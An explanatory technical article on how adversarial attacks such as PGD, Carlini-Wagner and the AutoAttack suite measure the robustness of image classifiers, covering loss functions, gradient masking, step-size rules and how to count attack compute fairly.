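# Comparing adversarial attacks at equal iteration budgets: how fast PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack losses converge on ensemble defenses

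## What a robustness number is and how attacks produce it

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to a picture's pixels so slight that a person would hardly notice them can make a classifier return a wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and an adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for one.

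Researchers who build a classifier to withstand such changes test it by running an attack on a set of images. They report the share of images on which the attack found no change that fools the model, say 55%, as the model's robustness. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model. A weaker attack, or the same attack run for less time, would have fooled the model on fewer images and produced a higher number.

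### What counts as an adversarial example

For each picture, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. It doesn't change which class ranks first, but it exaggerates leads. A class that is 20 logits ahead of a single rival gets a probability within about two billionths of 1, which can make an attack fail.

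For a picture x with correct label y, x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y and the size of the change δ is at most ε, the perturbation bound. The definition only makes sense if the classifier labels x correctly.

There are two common ways to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ bound lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ2 bound lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard of defended classifiers with fixed bounds. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes, the bound is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it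 is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 before they are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means that each colour value may change by at most eight levels.

The bound and the attacker's knowledge make up what researchers call a threat model. Under white-box access, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how the output responds to each pixel. Most of the attacks in this comparison depend on that computation.

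### How the search runs

A white-box attack starts from a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attack changes the pixels in those directions, and if the resulting picture is outside the bound, moves it back to the nearest point inside. This whole update is one iteration, and projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats it.

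An attack on an image can end as soon as the label flips, which is called early stopping, or run until the iteration budget is used up. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries does not check for success along the way and always runs to the end. A restart is a fresh run from another starting point, usually a random one, with the best result kept.

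In their measurements on twelve defended models, with a limit of 1,000 iterations, the images that PGD broke took a median of two or three steps. But they also note that some images need thousands. An evaluator cannot know beforehand which images those are, and so has to decide how long to keep attacking every image that did not break right away.

### Why the number is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the bound. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size by trying them all. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Evaluators therefore run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly.

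The attack's two possible outcomes are worth very different amounts as evidence. A success is proof: anyone can feed the changed picture to the model and look at the label. A failure proves nothing of the kind, since, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out, a stronger attack might still find an adversarial example where this one did not. The published number nevertheless counts every failure of the search as robustness of the model. It can come out too high, and on the given test pictures it cannot come out too low, provided the attack really stayed inside the bound. (That proviso is not idle. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had to correct their own first version, in which a bug had produced changes ten times larger than the bound.)

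Mathematical certification gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack by proving for some pictures that no adversarial example exists. This bound is often very loose, but occasionally it is close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, reduced the accuracy of one classifier of handwritten digits to 93.96%, while its certified lower bound was 93.32%. No future attack can therefore lower the result by more than 0.64 points. For most defenses, the lower bound is missing or useless, and the reader has only the upper bound.

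Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly. Attack A makes the model misclassify 40 of them and attack B 45, so robust accuracy is 60% under A and 55% under B. Both attacks succeed on 33 of the pictures, A alone on 7 and B alone on 12. Together they succeed on 52, so robust accuracy under the two attacks combined is 48%.

A paper may report the 60% or the 55% if it names the attack beside the figure, but it may report only the 48% as the model's robust accuracy, because the attacks together found adversarial examples for the other 52 pictures. The average of 60% and 55% is not a meaningful measure of robustness, since a real attacker would use whichever method works on each picture. Even the 48% is an upper bound, because a third attack might lower it further.

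AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, applies this rule to a fixed sequence of four attacks, running each later attack only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. The union is often barely lower than the result of the best single attack. On one well-known CIFAR-10 model, the best single attack left 59.54% of the pictures correctly classified, and all four together left 59.53%. The difference was larger on another model, which classified 79.28% of the unchanged pictures correctly. Run separately, the four attacks left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, so the third broke no pictures, and together they left 18.50%.

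Even that estimate was far too high. Croce and colleagues later ran the most successful of the four attacks, a random search that uses no gradients, with 30 restarts instead of one run, and the same model's measured robustness fell to 7.40%. This is an extreme case, and the drops are smaller at the top of the leaderboard. When *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) added more and more attacks against the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models, measured robustness kept falling but stayed less than one point below AutoAttack's figure.

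### Stopped too soon, or stuck

An attack may fail on an image because no adversarial example exists, which is the case the robustness number is supposed to count. But it may also fail because it ran out of iterations while still approaching one, or because it got stuck at a point from which it would never have reached one. More iterations help only if the attack stopped too soon.

ADP, a defense built from several networks, is an example of an attack stopping too soon. Its designers tested it with gradient attacks of 10 iterations at a step of ε/10, so the steps add up to exactly ε. Starting from the original image, a pixel could reach the edge of the bound only on the last step, and only if every step moved it in the same direction. Starting from a random point on the opposite side, it might not reach that edge at all. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes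 it as odd that attacks from the original image tended to do better than attacks from random points, and suggests that more iterations would probably raise the success rate. Having too few steps would explain well why the random starts did worse.

An attack can get stuck in a literal loop. Ordinary PGD under an ℓ∞ bound moves every pixel value up or down by the same fixed amount, and on a deterministic model the next point depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues found that this happens very often. Typically the search sits on the edge of the allowed region and hops back and forth between two points because the loss is higher outside the region. On one CIFAR-10 model, the images that the attack failed to fool had entered a loop after a median of 33 steps, so the remaining 967 of the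 usual 1,000 would have made no difference.

A loop shows that this run is over, but the picture may still not be robust. Their results on two models separate the two kinds of failure, though the differences are small. On a CIFAR-10 model where loops formed early, raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 iterations left robust accuracy at 59.05%. Using 500 iterations on new random starts, one after each loop, lowered it to 58.78%, a net drop of 27 pictures out of 10,000. On a CIFAR-100 model where loops rarely formed, new starts did not help, while the longer run lowered robust accuracy from 45.02% to 44.93%.

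Gradient masking causes far bigger errors. Zhang and colleagues define a model as masking its gradients when the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. A method that follows the gradient will not reach these examples, even though they exist.

The simplest way this happens is that very large logits saturate the softmax. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined classified 81.30% of unchanged pictures correctly and 79.67% under an improved version of PGD, which would have made it remarkably robust. Its logits were so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to 1 at the computer's precision. The usual loss depends on that probability, so its gradient was computed as zero for almost every pixel, and even a thousand steps would make little progress. Croce and Hein divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's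 predictions, and plain PGD started working. Under the full AutoAttack, the model's accuracy fell to 40.22%.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three other ways gradients can become unreliable. Shattered gradients occur when an operation in the defense has no proper derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients occur when the defense adds randomness, so each computation gives a different direction. Exploding or vanishing gradients often occur when a defense feeds a network's output back in as input many times. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on such effects.

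An attack can both run out of steps and get stuck. The defense that Zhang and colleagues re-examined reads predictions off several layers of one network, adds random noise to the input, and merges the predictions by an unusual sorting rule. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack. PGD with 500 steps lowered that to 54.0%, which they attributed to the number of steps, since more steps help against the noise. A larger drop, to 32.6%, came when they replaced the sorting rule with a simple average, attacked that easier model and applied the resulting images to the real one. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, taking more steps and using a different loss lowered accuracy to about 11%. Most of the original 61.8% was therefore due to the attack's failure to find adversarial examples that existed, and more steps alone would have revealed only a small part of that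 failure.

### Ensembles, and the question about speed

An ensemble defense consists of several networks, called sub-models, trained so that a picture that fools one does not fool the others. A combining rule merges their outputs by averaging their probabilities, taking a majority vote or summing their logits. Adversarial training, the best-tested defense for a single network, trains the network on adversarial examples made to fool it, which usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ensembles are attractive because they might avoid this loss.

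Yu, Gao and Xu argue in *MORA* (2022) that standard attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensemble defenses. They propose an attack that they report converges orders of magnitude faster and succeeds on more images.

Suppose one attack reduces an ensemble's accuracy to 20% in 10 steps, and another needs 500 steps to do the same. A robustness number from the slower attack may still be right if the attack ran for at least 500 steps, though it used more compute than necessary. If the attack stopped at 100 steps, the number is too high, by an amount that depends on the accuracy it had reached by then. However, the slower attack might instead level off at 35% no matter how long it runs, and someone who saw only the first 100 steps could easily mistake one case for the other.

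## The attacks being compared: PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the AutoAttack losses

A gradient attack consists of a loss and a rule for changing the image to increase that loss, but the usual names don't clearly separate the two. PGD is a rule that works with any loss. "Carlini-Wagner" (C&W or CW) can mean a complete attack or only its loss. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks apply the same rule, APGD, to different losses. If PGD on one loss converges more slowly than APGD on another, the difference could come from either the loss or the rule, so a fair test changes only one at a time.

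### One step of PGD

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test of a defended model. Under an ℓ∞ bound, one step is

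x_new = P( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

Computing the gradient ∇L(x) takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The sign function turns each number in the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so each colour value moves up or down by the step size α or stays the same. P projects the result back inside the bound and clips colour values to the valid range.

For example, a colour value might originally be 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A random start puts it at 105. Its gradient is positive, so it moves to 107. If the gradient is positive again, the next step takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The step is the same size whether the gradient is 0.003 or 3.

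Under an ℓ∞ bound, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant has no effect, but a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not move in that step. Under an ℓ2 bound, attackers usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, which also removes the effect of the loss's scale.

On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 8, a single step of size ε left 56.1% of the images correctly classified. Seven steps of size 2 left 50.0%, and twenty left 45.8%.

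They also argued that PGD is close to the best that any attack using only gradients can do. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient methods would not find points with much higher loss. The runs are good evidence about the value of the cross-entropy loss on those models. But an attack succeeds by changing the predicted label, and a high cross-entropy doesn't always mean the label is close to changing. An attack with a different loss can therefore find errors that PGD on cross-entropy misses.

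Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Gradient Descent* that the gradient is computed without accounting for the projection that follows it. The attack may keep stepping outside the bound and being projected back, while an adversarial example lies in another direction inside the bound. Their attack replaces the strict projection with a growing penalty for leaving the bound. In targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class, it found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples on average than APGD with the same loss. The gain is small, and they tuned the penalty separately for each defense, which APGD does not require.

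### The original Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes ε in advance and looks for any error inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that makes a model return a chosen wrong class t. For the ℓ2 norm, their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared size of the change δ. The second is a penalty based on f, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of class t, or zero if that difference is negative. While another class has a higher logit than t, lowering f narrows the gap. Once t has the highest logit, f is zero and only the size of the change is left to reduce.

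The weight c sets the balance between the two terms. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found it best to use the smallest c that works, which differs from picture to picture. When they compared versions of the attack, they therefore tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 updates for each with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step for every pixel using past gradients. That makes 200,000 updates for one picture and one target class, or 1.8 million if the attacker tries all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10. Much of this was a safety margin, since 92% of the time Adam had come within 5% of its best result after 1,000 updates.

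Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w. Every w gives a valid pixel between 0 and 1, so nothing needs clipping. Their attack also sets no perturbation bound, so it has no projection step. It returns a distance for each picture, and the evaluator counts how many distances exceed a chosen bound ε. A single run therefore gives robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD must be rerun for each one.

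The ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty. If the first term is the largest change to any pixel, its gradient acts only on that pixel, and the optimization can alternate between two pixels without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced this term with a penalty on every change above a threshold. When all changes are below it, the attack lowers the threshold by a tenth and continues.

Carlini and Wagner's lasting contribution was the function f, which they chose from seven candidates. Another candidate was identical except that it used softmax probabilities instead of logits. With target classes drawn at random, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 test cases using the logit version and on 44% using the probability version.

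Carlini and Wagner traced such failures to the shape of the softmax. As the original image is changed into an adversarial example, the target class's logit rises roughly linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. For one of the softmax-based candidates, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end.

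### PGD on the margin loss

Mądry and colleagues used only the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack. They ran ordinary PGD on it, with 30 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on handwritten digits, and labelled the result "CW" in their tables. Many later papers do the same. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls the function the margin loss, which avoids confusing it with the full attack.

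PGD on the margin loss and the original Carlini-Wagner attack have little in common apart from the loss. PGD uses a fixed ε, has no weight c to search over, and usually accepts any wrong class. It also runs for far fewer steps, 30 compared with 200,000. If a table lists "C&W" with a value of ε and a few dozen steps, the attack is almost certainly PGD on the margin loss. If the table gives average distortions or a number of binary-search steps, it is the original attack. Some papers give none of these details, which makes their C&W results hard to use in any comparison of speed.

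Confusing PGD on the margin loss with the original Carlini-Wagner attack can decide the outcome of a comparison at equal iteration budgets. If both attacks get 100 updates per picture, PGD uses all of them on one search. The original attack divides them among its 20 values of c, which leaves five updates for each, far too few for any of them to settle. It would look very weak, although with its usual number of steps it succeeded on every picture in its designers' tests.

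### Three losses on the same logits

Write z_y for the logit of the true class and p_y for its probability. Write z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on for the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The three losses in the comparison are

- cross-entropy = −log p_y
- margin = (highest wrong-class logit) − z_y
- DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong-class logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss together with AutoAttack. It is the margin loss divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

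The gradient of each loss with respect to the picture is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. For cross-entropy the weights are

∇(cross-entropy) = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. A step along it lowers the true logit and raises every wrong one, each in proportion to its probability. The margin gradient is simply ∇z_r − ∇z_y, where r is the leading wrong class. For a correctly classified picture, let u = z₁ − z₂ and v = z₁ − z₃. The quotient rule then gives

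∇(DLR) = (∇z₂ − ∇z₁) / v + (u / v²) · (∇z₁ − ∇z₃)

If a four-class model returns the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the true class first, its probabilities are about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006.

| Loss | Value | Weight on true class (5) | On the 3 | On the 1 | On the 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | −0.138 | +0.117 | +0.016 | +0.006 |
| Margin | −2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |

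Only DLR pushes the third-largest logit down. Croce and Hein included the denominator for this reason, because it favours points where one rival class's logit is close to the true class's and well above the others.

The margin loss and DLR are positive exactly when the model errs, but cross-entropy has no such threshold. Two images with logits (5, 4, 4, 4) and (5, 4.9, 1, 0), where the first class is the true one, show the difference. The true class leads by 1 in the first image and by only 0.1 in the second, so the second is closer to being misclassified. Yet cross-entropy is 0.74 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so an attack that maximises it would choose the first. The margin loss is higher for the second (−0.1 against −1), and so is DLR (−0.025 against −1). Cross-entropy does have an advantage against defenses that add randomness, because maximising it keeps lowering the model's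 confidence in the true class, which makes the error more likely to persist on the next random draw.

### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Multiplying all four logits by 10, to 50, 30, 10 and 0, doesn't change the prediction. The margin loss goes from −2 to −20, but DLR stays at −0.5 because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by 10. The probability of the true class rises from 0.862 to about 0.999999998.

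Neural networks usually compute in 32-bit arithmetic, where the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The computer therefore rounds this probability to exactly 1, which makes the cross-entropy exactly 0. The weight on the true class, −(1 − p_y), also becomes zero, so the attack no longer pushes that logit down.

The rest of the gradient is also nearly zero. The leading rival still has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit numbers can represent, and a sign step discards the gradient's magnitude. In exact arithmetic, the true class would have an almost equal and opposite weight, so the direction would be practically the same as for the margin loss. Rounding sets the true class's weight to zero, so the attack keeps raising the rival even where this raises the true class more.

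Multiplying the original logits by 100 increases the true class's lead to 200 and lowers the rival's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for every wrong class. All the weights and signs are then zero, so PGD cannot move. Croce and Hein say the gradient disappears entirely in practice because of this limited range of exponents.

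Scaling the logits by a factor of 100 is realistic. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a constant, typically 100, during training and omits the division afterwards. The mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 on the undefended network and 482 on the distilled one. Earlier attacks failed because their gradients had become zero, which made the defense look nearly perfect, but Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits succeeded on every image.

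Very small logits also hinder attacks. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 defended CIFAR-10 models and found two whose logits were all close to zero and whose predictions never had a probability above 0.51. They suggest that with such small logits, the loss changes too little between iterations.

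Small logits cause another problem by making the gradient weights nearly equal. If the example logits are divided by 100, to 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the weights on the three wrong classes become 0.252, 0.247 and 0.244. The attack then raises all three almost equally instead of concentrating on the one closest to overtaking the correct class. When Schwinn and colleagues rescaled the logits of one of these models before computing the loss, and kept APGD as the update rule, its robust accuracy fell from 52.34% to 18.29%.

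Croce and Hein warn that the margin loss also depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. But multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor does not change the direction of a sign step unless the numbers become too large or too small to represent. For most models, then, the practical difference between the margin loss and DLR must come from DLR's denominator.

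### Why DLR needs three classes, and four when it has a target

With only two classes, there is no third logit to put in the denominator. Using the second logit instead would not help, because the numerator and denominator would then be equal for every correctly classified picture, giving each one a loss of −1.

The targeted form has the same problem one place further down. If the chosen target t happens to rank third, then z_y − z_t equals z₁ − z₃ and the ratio is stuck at −1 again. Croce and Hein therefore average the third and fourth logits:

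targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

In the example, targeting the class with logit 1 gives −4/4.5, or about −0.89, which can change with the image. The formula needs at least four classes, so it can't be used on a classifier with three.

The margin loss also has a targeted form, the highest non-target logit minus the target logit, which Lin and colleagues found can stall. One iteration lowers the highest non-target logit, which leaves another class highest. The next iteration lowers that class's logit, and the first class becomes highest again. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, the prediction returned to the same class at least ten times at some ε for 226 of 512 images.

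This is a failure for an attacker who needs one particular label, but it matters much less for robust accuracy, where any wrong label counts as a successful attack. If two classes alternate as the model's top prediction, at least one of them must be wrong, so the model has already misclassified the image.

### How APGD chooses its steps

PGD requires the user to choose a step size α, and the best value differs from model to model. Croce and Hein object that the step size stays fixed whether or not the loss is still rising and however many iterations remain. With APGD, the user sets only the number of iterations.

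It begins with an ordinary sign step of size 2ε. This is the full width of the permitted range, so the first step carries a pixel from anywhere in the range to one of its edges. From then on, each iteration makes two calculations:

u = P( x + η · sign(∇L(x)) )

x_new = P( x + 0.75 · (u − x) + 0.25 · (x − x_prev) )

The first is a PGD step with the current step size η. The second goes three quarters of the way to u and adds a quarter of the previous move. This second part is the momentum. (The 0.75 that papers give as the momentum setting is the weight of the new step.)

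Suppose ε is 8 and a pixel starts at its original value. The first step has size 16, and the projection stops it at +8. If the gradient's sign then flips, u is −8, and the new position is 8 − 12 + 2 = −2. Plain PGD with the same step size would have moved to −8, then back to +8 after another flip. Many PGD runs get trapped in this kind of two-point loop. Momentum makes this loop less likely but does not rule out others.

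After every iteration, APGD compares the loss with the highest value so far and stores the picture if it is better. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size was the same at the last checkpoint and did not change there, and the highest loss has not improved since.

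The second condition catches loops that the first misses. If an attack repeats three small rises and one large drop, exactly 75% of its steps raise the loss, yet it never reaches a new high. After APGD halves the step size at one checkpoint, it skips this condition at the next, so the smaller step has one full period to reach a new high. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also continues from the best stored image.

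The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the total number of iterations, starting at 22%. Each gap between checkpoints is three percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than six points. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At the first checkpoint, the attack keeps the step size if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If the attack halves it at every checkpoint, the step size falls from 16 levels to 8, 4, 2 and so on, and reaches an eighth of a level after iteration 93. The checkpoint at 99 has no effect because the attack ends there and returns its best picture.

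In a 20-iteration run, the checkpoints would be 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 and 20. Such a run can halve its step after iteration 5, whereas a 100-iteration run keeps the full 2ε until iteration 22. The result at step 20 of a 100-iteration run therefore does not show what APGD can do in 20 steps. Croce and Hein's longer runs rose more slowly at first and ended higher.

The choice of loss affects this rule more than it affects PGD, because APGD uses the loss to judge its progress and to decide which picture to return to. With cross-entropy, it would prefer a picture with logits (5, 4, 4, 4) to one with logits (5, 4.9, 1, 0) and resume its search from the first, even though it is ten times further from an error. Halving the step also cannot help if rounding has made the gradient zero everywhere.

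Croce and Hein also found models on which plain PGD beat APGD. Most of these models had masked gradients, and PGD did best on them with a constant step of 2ε. Steps that large make the attack closer to a guided random search than to gradient ascent, and APGD stops using them when they no longer raise the loss.

### What AutoAttack contains

The standard version, for models without randomness, runs these four attacks with fixed settings:

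| Attack | What it optimises | Runs per picture | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations |
| APGD | Targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| FAB | Size of the change, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Margin loss, without gradients | 1 | Up to 5,000 model evaluations |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

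Running an attack separately for different target classes makes sense because untargeted attacks keep producing the same few errors. Schwinn and colleagues found that cats were mostly misclassified as dogs and cars as trucks. A given cat image may be easier to turn into a frog, but an attack that always raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class may never find that error. Croce and Hein got lower robust accuracy with the targeted form on nearly all their CIFAR and ImageNet models.

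Researchers who compare the AutoAttack losses on their own often use the untargeted DLR loss in a single run. "APGD on DLR" then means 100 iterations, whereas AutoAttack normally runs 900 with the targeted form. For randomized defenses, AutoAttack switches to the untargeted form and averages 20 gradients at each step.

The other two attacks are included to find adversarial examples that APGD misses. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between two classes as a flat surface, then moves to a point on that surface near the original image. Each time FAB crosses the real boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts again, which shrinks the change to the image. Rescaling the logits does not affect the result.

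*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts from random vertical stripes under ℓ∞, then repeatedly recolours a square at a random position, setting each colour channel to the minimum or maximum of its permitted range. It keeps the new square only if the margin loss improves. The attack uses only the model's output scores, so uninformative gradients do not affect it.

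## How to count the cost of an attack

Papers usually give the length of an attack in iterations, as in "PGD with 500 iterations", but some attacks do far more work per iteration than others. Nearly all of that work is running the network forwards to compute the logits and backwards to compute the gradient. PGD and APGD need one forward pass and one backward pass per iteration.

### What an iteration count leaves out

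Some attacks need more passes per step, and the number can depend on the implementation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, counted the passes that different implementations of the same attacks make. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes, although one pass on their difference would be enough. EAD, an attack that favours changing few pixels, used 923 forward and 923 backward passes per image in one library, and 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes in another.

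Restarts multiply the compute an attack uses. Yu and colleagues give PGD 500 iterations against ensembles, split into five runs of 100. Someone else might write "500 iterations, five restarts" for five runs of 500, which use five times as much compute.

Target classes also multiply the cost, and they are easier to miss. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, used a genetic algorithm to find good sequences of existing attacks. Their best sequence under an ℓ∞ bound has three attacks, of 50, 25 and 125 steps. These add up to 200 steps, but they list the cost as 800, four times as many. The first two attacks are multi-targeted, and if each runs once for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10, the total is 9 × (50 + 25) + 125 = 800.

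An attack may also take preparatory steps, which should be included in the count. ODI-PGD chooses its starting points by changing the image so that the logits move in a random direction. Mao and colleagues ran it with 20 restarts of 150 steps, each after 10 preparatory steps, for a total of 3,200 steps rather than 3,000.

An iteration count may also leave out a search over the attack's settings. The original Carlini-Wagner attack tries several penalty weights, and its "number of iterations" may refer to just one of them. Attacks like PGD use a fixed ε, so an evaluator who wants the smallest successful change has to run them at several values. Cinà and colleagues allowed ten such runs within a limit of 2,000 passes per image, which leaves about 100 PGD steps per run.

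One query of Square Attack is a single forward pass, so 5,000 queries are much cheaper than 5,000 steps of PGD.

### One image under AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines most of these complications. The table shows how much computation it needs for one image that all four of its attacks fail to break, with the settings that Croce and Hein specify.

| Attack | Steps or queries | Forward passes | Backward passes |
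|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB | 9 × 100 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 6,900 | 7,800 | 1,900 |

The two forward passes per FAB step are an inference from other people's counts, which the next table checks. (The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper mentions five restarts for each of the three gradient attacks, which would make 1,500 gradient steps. Their detailed description gives the 1,900 used here.)

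Yu and colleagues list AutoAttack's worst-case cost as 4.9k iterations, which matches none of these totals. The figure probably comes from Mao and colleagues, who list 4,850. They define cost as the number of gradient evaluations, but by that definition the total should be 1,900.

The figure of 4,850 probably counts pairs of passes. AutoAttack makes 7,800 + 1,900 = 9,700 passes, and half of that is 4,850. The same rule explains another entry in the list by Mao and colleagues, 1,350 for FAB alone, which makes 1,800 + 900 = 2,700 passes. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the explanation is still inferred from the numbers.

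If it is right, "iterations" is the wrong label, but the comparison with PGD is fair. Each PGD step takes one pair of passes, forward and backward, so 500 steps take 500 pairs, and AutoAttack takes 9.7 times as many.

### Worst case and average

The 9,700 passes are a worst case. AutoAttack skips pictures that the model already gets wrong or that an earlier attack has broken, so the average number of passes depends on how many pictures remain after each stage.

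Croce and Hein's results for one CIFAR-10 model, on all 10,000 test pictures, are enough to estimate how much computation AutoAttack uses. The model classifies 8,969 of the unchanged pictures correctly. The estimate assumes that the attacks run in AutoAttack's order and that each attack runs in full on a picture, even if it succeeds early. It ignores the few extra passes needed to check results.

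| Attack | Pictures entering | Forward passes (millions) | Backward passes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 8,969 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 6,174 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| FAB | about 5,954 | 10.72 | 5.36 |
| Square Attack | about 5,954 | 29.77 | 0 |
| Total | | 46.94 | 11.81 |

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, measured 47.10 million forward passes and 11.70 million backward passes for AutoAttack on the same model. Both are within 1% of the estimate. If FAB used only one forward pass per step, the estimate would have been about 41.6 million forward passes, so FAB almost certainly uses two.

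AutoAttack would have made 97 million passes if all 10,000 pictures had required the maximum number. It made about 59 million, and roughly 98% of those were on pictures it never broke. The first attack accounted for about 93% of the successes and 3% of the passes. FAB and Square Attack made more than three quarters of the passes and broke at most one more picture, but an evaluator can't know beforehand whether a given model will require them.

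Early stopping on success therefore saves little computation on a model that resists attack well, and a great deal on a weak one. Liu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on a model with a robust accuracy of 1.35%. The attack needed 3.10 million forward and 2.30 million backward passes, less than a tenth of the total for the stronger model.

The average is an awkward measure of speed because it falls when an attack takes fewer steps, but also when the attack breaks more pictures or the model is weaker. The worst case depends only on the attack's settings, but it can badly overstate how much computation an evaluator will use.

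An attack with a higher worst-case iteration count can still use fewer passes in practice. Liu and colleagues propose Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) as a replacement for AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues list A3's worst case as 12k iterations, about two and a half times AutoAttack's. But on nearly 50 models, Liu and colleagues found that A3 used on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack.

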